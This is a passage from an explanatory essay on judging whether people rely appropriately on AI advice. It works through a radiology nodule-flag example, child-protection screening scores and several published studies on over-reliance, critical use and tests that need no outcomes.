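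Someone who had to follow the adviser 22 times would get the highest expected score, 31.2, by following it in the 20 routine cases and two unusual ones. The person's reliance loss is therefore 0.8 ÷ 8, or 10%, and the discrimination loss is 1.2 ÷ 8, or 15%.

Scored against the answer key, this person under-relied on the adviser in six cases and over-relied in four, and so seemed slightly too sceptical. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, the person was slightly too trusting, because they followed the adviser 22 times and the ideal was 20. Even the ideal decision-maker would have got eight cases wrong, because nothing they could see distinguished those cases from the others.

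Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, Gagan Bansal and co-workers had asked people to answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suggested that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this harmed their results very little. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, but helping them recognise its weak answers might have helped a lot.

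These results involve some hindsight. The main estimates treat nearly every case as unique, so the "ideal" decision-maker in effect knows which answer was right, and real people look worse than they should. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Either way, the benchmark comes from cases with known answers, so an evaluator who doesn't need the answer for this patient's nodule still needs the earlier study of 1,000 others.

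#### What people need to know to make the best choice

It is unfair to blame people for missing the best choice if they had no way of finding it. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice, and three of those did so only in some conditions.

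They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants learn that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Nobody tells them how often flights are late. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10% of flights are late, a flight the model predicts will be late has only a 31% chance of being late, and participants should book it. If 30% are late, the chance is 63%, and they shouldn't. A researcher who scores booking a flight predicted to be late as under-reliance is partly testing whether participants guessed the delay rate.

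Hospitals can create the same problem by telling radiologists that a program is "90% accurate" but not how many of its flags turn out to be cancer. Radiologists then can't work out when to dismiss a flag.

#### Who decides how bad a missed cancer is

Whether dismissing a flag is appropriate also depends on *k*, and people may reasonably disagree about its value. Suppose one doctor sets *k* at 20 and another at 50. If nobody has opened the older scan, the chance of cancer is 3% and the limit is about 32, so the first doctor would dismiss the flag and the second would order a biopsy. An evaluator who picks one value and calls the other doctor's choice an error is only expressing a preference. In child protection, where important goals go unrecorded, people may not even agree on what the score should include.

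But the two doctors agree about A and C. Dismissing an unchanged nodule is better when *k* is below 194, and a biopsy is better for a nodule that has grown when *k* is above about 14. An evaluator can therefore report the range of *k* for which a verdict holds, and leave the verdict open when reasonable people would choose values of *k* on both sides of the limit.

Hullman and colleagues discuss a related worry, "value collapse", which is that giving people one explicit set of values to aim for can narrow their behaviour in harmful ways. They reply that when researchers explain a task poorly and people's choices vary as a result, this isn't evidence that their values differ. That reply is convincing for experiments, but the worry is more serious in a workplace, where staff who know that managers score them on one number may neglect whatever that number doesn't measure.

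### Judging it by reasons and checks

When an adviser is much better than the person it advises, the person may do best to follow its advice nearly every time. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was consistently better at it. An ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering the participants' own opinions. Yet Raees and Papangelis write that accepting all of an accurate system's advice is not appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. If they are right, appropriate reliance depends on how a person reaches a decision as well as on the decision itself.

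Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, propose a standard of this kind for settings such as social work, where no label matches both the AI's target and the worker's goals. They define "critical use" as a person's ability to weigh an AI's prediction against relevant knowledge that the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's advice. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI's predictions in a pattern similar to that of experienced workers. To explain their decisions, they drew on the written case narratives, which the model couldn't use.

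The experiment shows that people can learn this way of working quickly. Their decisions may not have been better, though, because experienced workers might be wrong in the same cases.

Weighing a recommendation is harder when the adviser gives no reasons. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital dealt with this problem when using AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. A radiologist who can't see why a program flagged a nodule can still question the result by returning to the image or finding an older one. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on transparency in medical AI, argues that designers should make it easier to question results. Doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can decide whether to change their judgment,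 and may become better doctors by doing so.

Radiologist A meets this standard and B doesn't, only because B didn't look at the older scan. Both made the same choice about nodules with the same chance of cancer. B can be criticised for skipping the check even though it would have changed nothing, because B couldn't have known that. With *k* at 20, dismissing all 1,000 nodules unchecked would miss 30 cancers, which is as bad as 600 unnecessary biopsies. Opening every older scan and ordering biopsies only for nodules that were new or larger would lead to 388 unnecessary biopsies and three missed cancers, equivalent to 448 unnecessary biopsies. The check therefore saves the equivalent of 152 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 patients, or about 0.15 each, and spending a few minutes with an old scan is surely less of a burden than that. Someone who judges B by the best choice available could make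 the same criticism, if they count not looking as one of B's choices.

#### Justifying trust in a whole process

Patients usually can't examine a radiologist's reasons, so they need some other basis for accepting the result. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, answer with a version of reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. The process here is the whole arrangement of person, program and workplace, and they describe three kinds of evidence that it is reliable:

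- *Past performance*, including whether the person and the AI together have done better than either alone, and whether people have caught the AI's errors.
- *Scientific standards*, such as whether the AI predicts the right thing and whether anyone has tested it on similar patients.
- *Working practices*, such as training, records of overrides, monitoring for errors and telling staff when the software changes.

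They give the example of a dermatologist who uses an AI to classify skin images, studies the cases where she and the AI disagree, and asks colleagues about the difficult ones. Her clinic regularly compares the AI alone, the dermatologists alone, and the two together. A patient has good reason to accept her diagnosis even though nobody yet knows whether it is right.

In another example, a mathematics student uses a free chatbot that often makes mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbooks. This process can be more reliable than the chatbot itself, so a classmate has some reason to accept the answers, though a much weaker one than in the previous example.

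One objection is that this still depends on correctness, since a reliable process is by definition one that usually gives good answers. Ferrario and colleagues accept that measuring past performance requires known answers and that such measures can't establish whom to believe in the case at hand. They treat a good record as evidence about the process, and this evidence can support a decision even when the right answer is unknown. The record is less useful when the software or the patients change. If no one has ever known the answers, as with some child-protection decisions, only the other two kinds of evidence remain, and neither shows directly that the decisions are right.

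#### When good reasons protect a habit

A standard based on reasons may reward people who are good at explaining what they were going to do anyway. Radiologist C also has a reason, since the program does flag too many nodules. If C's colleagues all agree that small nodules are rarely anything to worry about, they will approve every dismissal they review. The critical-use experiment is open to the same objection, because novices who learn to disagree with an AI as experienced workers do could be learning those workers' prejudices.

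An evaluator can answer this partly by testing whether the stated reasons affect the decision. If a radiologist says that a nodule hasn't changed, a second reader can measure it on both scans. The hospital can also show radiologists pairs of archived cases that look the same except that the nodule has grown in one. A radiologist who dismisses the flag in both cases isn't relying on the comparison, even if they write that they are. C fails this test, which the hospital can run without knowing which nodules were cancer.

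The test can't show that growth is a good reason to worry. Only research on patients whose outcomes are known, such as the 1,000 in the example, can show that. Without such research, a profession can be consistent and careful but still wrong.

### Judging the advice by its overall results

A hospital could find out whether access to the program helps its patients by randomising access to the advice, as in the Dane County and Colorado trials. It would not have to judge individual dismissals, but it would need to follow up the patients in both groups in the same way.

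Such a trial can't show whether anyone used the advice well. Access might improve results even if radiologists wrongly dismiss a third of the useful flags, because they act on the rest. Radiologists might also weigh every flag sensibly and do no better, because the program gives them no new information. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that a randomised experiment can show that an AI's advice made people more accurate, but not that people without it decided badly given the information they had.

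Managers may reply that they don't need to judge each radiologist, because they are deciding whether to buy the program. They can also use randomisation to compare ways of relying on it. The hospital could require a randomly chosen half of its radiologists to open the older scan before dismissing a flag, then compare the two groups. This would evaluate the way B works, though still not B's decision about this patient.

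"Better overall" also depends on *k*, just as the Dane County comparison depended on the relative weight given to an unnecessary cash bail. If access led to eight fewer missed cancers but 300 more unnecessary biopsies, the program would be worth having with *k* at 50 but not at 20.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows the verdicts on the three dismissals, with *k* at 20 and no biopsy.

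| Standard | A: checked, unchanged | B: did not check | C: checked, had grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Unknown, 99.5% likely to be appropriate | Unknown, 99.5% likely to be appropriate | Unknown, 93.5% likely to be appropriate |
| Best choice available | Appropriate | Appropriate choice, but B should have looked | Inappropriate |
| Reasons and checks | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |
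| Overall results | No verdict on one dismissal | No verdict on one dismissal | No verdict on one dismissal |

The sceptic's conclusion holds for the first row and, in a different way, for the last. In the other two rows, an evaluator can reach a verdict on the day of the scan, and a later biopsy would not change it. If A's nodule turned out to be cancer, A's decision would have been sound despite the bad result. The hospital might still want to learn from the case, for example by checking whether 0.5% is the right figure for unchanged nodules.

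The two middle rows give different verdicts on B, and which one matters more depends on what the evaluator will use it for. A manager deciding whether this patient needs to come back should look at B's choice, because the older scan shows that dismissing the flag was reasonable. If the manager is deciding whether B needs more training, the missing check matters more, because B's next patient may have a nodule that has grown.

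Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Reliance can be appropriate in a useful sense even when a person rejects advice that turns out to be right. But the premise is partly true, because the 0.5% and 6.5% that separate A from C came from patients whose outcomes were known. Without such knowledge, an evaluator could confirm that a radiologist was careful and consistent, but not that the radiologist was careful about the right things.

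### What can be tested when outcomes are missing

Premise 2 often holds for single cases, but evaluators can still learn a good deal about how people use advice. Some tests need no outcomes, and others need them only for a sample of cases.

#### Scores that were wrong on the screen

In Allegheny County, hotline staff saw some scores that were wrong, which created an accidental experiment. An evaluator who knows what the tool should have displayed can tell that a score was wrong without knowing what happened to the child. A 2020 study of this episode by Maria De-Arteaga and co-workers found, as mentioned earlier, that staff were good at overriding erroneous scores.

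Invented figures show how such a comparison can work and how it might mislead.

| Score on the screen | Correct score | Children investigated, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 80 |
| 18 | 8 | 45 |
| 8 | 8 | 30 |

Staff investigated far fewer children when a score of 18 was a mistake, so they weren't simply obeying the score. But this doesn't prove that they noticed anything wrong with it. Staff who ignored the tool completely would produce the same kind of difference, because they would judge the children from the call and the family's records, which also differ between the two groups.

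The last row helps to separate the explanations. If staff had ignored the tool, they would have investigated about as many children in the second row as in the third, since the correct score was 8 in both. They investigated 15 more in the second row, so the mistaken 18 influenced them, but much less than a correct 18 would have. This assumes that the errors occurred at random among children with the same correct score.

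Comparing displayed scores with correct ones can show whether staff resist faulty calculations, but not whether they resist a correctly calculated score that predicts the wrong thing. A child whose correct score is 8 might still be in immediate danger, and a screener who investigates for that reason would be counted in the second row as misled by the displayed score.

A hospital could test whether radiologists notice faults in the program before a real one occurs. In a training session, it could show them archived scans with some of the program's flags moved to places where the program had found nothing, and count how often they noticed. Doing this with current patients would be hard to defend, but radiologists who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

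#### Whether experts know something the records leave out

People who override an algorithm's advice often say they have information the algorithm lacks. Rohan Alur and co-workers have studied how to test this claim by checking whether experts' judgments add information about the outcome that the recorded features don't contain.

Suppose a hospital finds 40 pairs of patients who match on every feature the program uses, including nodule size and shape, age and smoking history. In each pair, one patient had cancer and the other didn't, and a radiologist was worried about only one of them. If radiologists knew nothing beyond the recorded features, they would have worried about the patient with cancer in about 20 pairs. If they did so in 29, chance would be a poor explanation, because guessing would do at least that well less than 1% of the time.

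The radiologists must then have used something outside the recorded features, such as the older scan or a remark from the patient. The hospital doesn't have to know what it was. This would be a good reason not to require them to follow every flag, though it wouldn't show which of their dismissals were right. A score of 22 out of 40 would be harder to interpret, because radiologists with a little extra knowledge could easily get it.

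This test does need outcomes for both patients in each pair. If the hospital knew the answer only for patients whose radiologist was worried enough to order a biopsy, it would have no complete pairs to compare. Ferrario and colleagues similarly point out that a 2024 framework by Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah can guide in advance how people and algorithms share decisions, but has to learn from cases with known answers first. The answers must also measure what the experts were trying to judge, which foster care placement often didn't for Allegheny's screeners.

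A hospital can get the outcomes it needs by inviting a random sample of patients with dismissed flags back for another scan. It would expect to find about one cancer among 200 dismissals like A's, and about 13 among 200 like C's. A sample of 200 would usually distinguish a department that works like A from one that works like C, even though the hospital would never learn whether the patient who moved abroad had cancer.
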